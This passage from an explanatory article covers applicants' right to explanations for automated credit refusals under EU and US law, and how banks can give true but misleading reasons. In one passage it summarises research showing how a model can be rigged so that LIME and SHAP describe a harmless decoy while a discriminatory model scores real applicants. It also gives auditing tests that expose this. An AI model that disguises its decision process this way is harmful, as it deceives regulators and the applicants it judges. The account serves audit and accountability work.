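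The exemption can arguably be read more narrowly. The amendment's preamble says the exemption lets companies keep selling and installing existing systems without new requirements or certification, which has little to do with an applicant's right to an explanation. But Article 111 makes an explicit exception for the Act's bans on certain uses of AI and none for Article 86. Until a court settles the question, a refused applicant has a stronger case under the GDPR, if the GDPR's conditions are met.

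BEUC wants official guidelines to connect explanations with complaints, so that someone who learns of a possible breach can take it to the authority that enforces the AI Act. It warns that the right to an explanation could otherwise become a formality. The Future of Privacy Forum reports in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that several member states have yet to appoint these authorities.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

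American law has a narrower duty that applies whether or not a lender uses AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific, main reasons for the refusal in an "adverse action notice". The law firm Goodwin, in *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), notes that lenders can't just cite their internal standards or say that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score.

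In 2022, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular requiring lenders that use complex algorithms to give an accurate statement of reasons, whatever the technology. It rejected the excuse that a model was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* describes an example the regulator added later. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of what they bought must give details of the behaviour that counted against the customer, because "purchasing history" is too vague.

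The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, notes that the CFPB did not dispute the documents' content in its withdrawal notice. Lenders must still give specific reasons because the statute that requires them is still in force, but they have less official guidance on how to do this with a complex model.

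Even the official commentary on the regulation that implements the Act leaves lenders a choice. It allows them to pick out the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. In this example, an applicant needs 80 points and gets 55:

| | Income | Savings | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 | 10 | 15 |
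| Average of those who just passed | 40 | 25 | 17 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 12 | 18 |

Compared with people who narrowly passed, a rejected applicant is 15 points behind on savings, 10 on income and 2 on credit history. Compared with all applicants, she is 15 behind on income, 3 on credit history and 2 on savings. If the lender gives two reasons, they will be savings and income by the first method but income and credit history by the second, and both notices would be accurate.

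### Explanations that look harmless

A lender that wants to hide something has even more freedom, because it chooses both the method and the wording, and it may not even need to lie. Suppose a bank requires 60 points for a loan and an applicant has 50. An extra €300 a month in income would have added 10 points, and living in another postcode would have added 15. The bank tells her only that she would have got the loan with €300 more. This is true and sounds like an ordinary financial reason, but it hides the fact that she would also have got the loan on her current income if she lived in that other postcode.

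The judgment in CK's case gives the applicant some protection. If the bank used her postcode, its explanation should let her see that. But a long list of data that includes her postcode would not show her that a different postcode would have reversed the decision.

Developers can also rig a model so that standard methods give false explanations. In 2020, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues did this with two such methods, LIME and SHAP, to disguise models they had built to discriminate by race or gender. Both methods test a model on altered copies of an application, many of which look unlike any real one, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A developer can train a small program to recognise these copies and send them to a second, harmless model. The discriminatory model still handles real applicants, but the explanation mostly describes the harmless one.

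That takes deliberate fraud, and a bank caught doing it would be in serious trouble. Choosing the most flattering of several defensible explanations is much easier and may not break any rule. A bank could also choose the most presentable of several equally accurate models before making any decisions.

### Who can check?

An applicant who sees only her own explanation usually can't tell whether it is true, because she has nothing to compare it with. The computer scientists Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan called this the bouncer problem in 2020, after nightclub bouncers who turn people away and invent a reason.

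Comparing notes with other people helps if the bank has stated a general rule. Suppose it claims to refuse everyone with savings below €5,000, but one in 200 of the people it approves has less than that. Finding one such person would disprove the claim. If the applicant asks five approved borrowers, she has a 2.5 per cent chance of finding one, and she would need to ask about 600 to have a 95 per cent chance.

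A narrower explanation is harder to disprove. If the bank tells her only that *she* would have got the loan with €5,000 in savings, other people's results can't contradict it, because those people all differ from her in other ways. To check it, she would need the bank to rerun the model with that one change.

The expert in CK's case included other people's scores in the list of required information because comparing them with hers might show CK whether Dun & Bradstreet had applied the same rule to everyone. Because those scores are other people's personal data, Dun & Bradstreet can ask a court or regulator to decide whether she sees them. Officials may therefore have to do much of the checking for her. The GDPR gives data protection regulators the power to obtain all the information they need for their work, a power that no applicant or outside researcher has.

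With that access, an auditor could begin by running past applications through the model and comparing the results with the decisions people received. This would show whether the bank had handed over the right model. In CK's case, it might have revealed why the score she got looked so much better than the one used to deny her the contract.

The auditor could then test the explanations. If the bank has told an applicant what change would have got them a loan, the auditor can make that change to the application and run the model again. If 300 randomly chosen explanations all pass, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the bank's explanations are false.

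Explanations that are true but leave out the postcode would also pass this test. To find those, the auditor needs a swap test that changes only the postcode on real applications. The swap test should also expose many models rigged in the way Slack and colleagues described. A real application with another plausible postcode still looks real, so the program that detects artificial copies is likely to pass it to the discriminatory model. But the auditor must first suspect the postcode, and the bank must have kept the version of the model that made the decisions. Researchers who can only submit applications from outside don't have the records and can't be sure that the bank treats their test cases like real ones.

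### Explanation or justification?

Some researchers conclude that people need a justification for the decision. In 2021, the computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguished explaining a decision, which means describing how a system reached it, from justifying it, which means showing that it meets an outside standard, such as a law or policy. A bank that says "We refused you because you shop at discount stores" could be explaining its decision faithfully and still have no good reason for it. To justify the refusal, the bank would have to show that where people shop predicts whether they repay, that the law allows it to use this information, and that the model's errors don't fall unfairly on one group.

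Huang and Grote note that the bank and the developers bear the burden of justification, while an applicant given a faithful explanation still has to work out for herself what might be wrong with the decision. Regulators can check statistical evidence about thousands of loans without trusting a method for explaining any one of them.

But a bank can justify its model in general and still get one person's facts wrong. Suppose it recorded the applicant's savings as €400 instead of €4,000. The model may be accurate, lawful and fair across groups, and no statistical test would pick out her case. If the bank tells her that her savings were too low, she will see the mistake because she knows how much she has. BEUC defends explanations as the minimum people need to detect mistakes, recognise unfair treatment and seek redress.

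A faithful explanation shows an affected person which entries in her data mattered to the decision and that correcting one might change it. She doesn't need an explanation to find a wrong entry in a short form, since she could ask for a copy of her data. But a credit file may have a hundred entries, and many errors in it will have made no difference to the result.

If everything in the file is right, an explanation may give her nothing to contest. She had only €400, and the bank counted it against her. Whether the bank was entitled to refuse her for that reason is a question of justification. BEUC's proposals partly address this by asking that an explanation under the AI Act help people recognise when a system relied on biased data, lacked proper testing or had no effective human supervision. She could not learn any of this from a list of the factors behind her score.

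The bank should justify the reasons it actually used. If the applicant learns that her postcode counted against her, she can ask the bank to show that this is lawful and that postcodes help to predict repayment. If the bank mentions only her income, it will probably never have to defend its use of the postcode to her.
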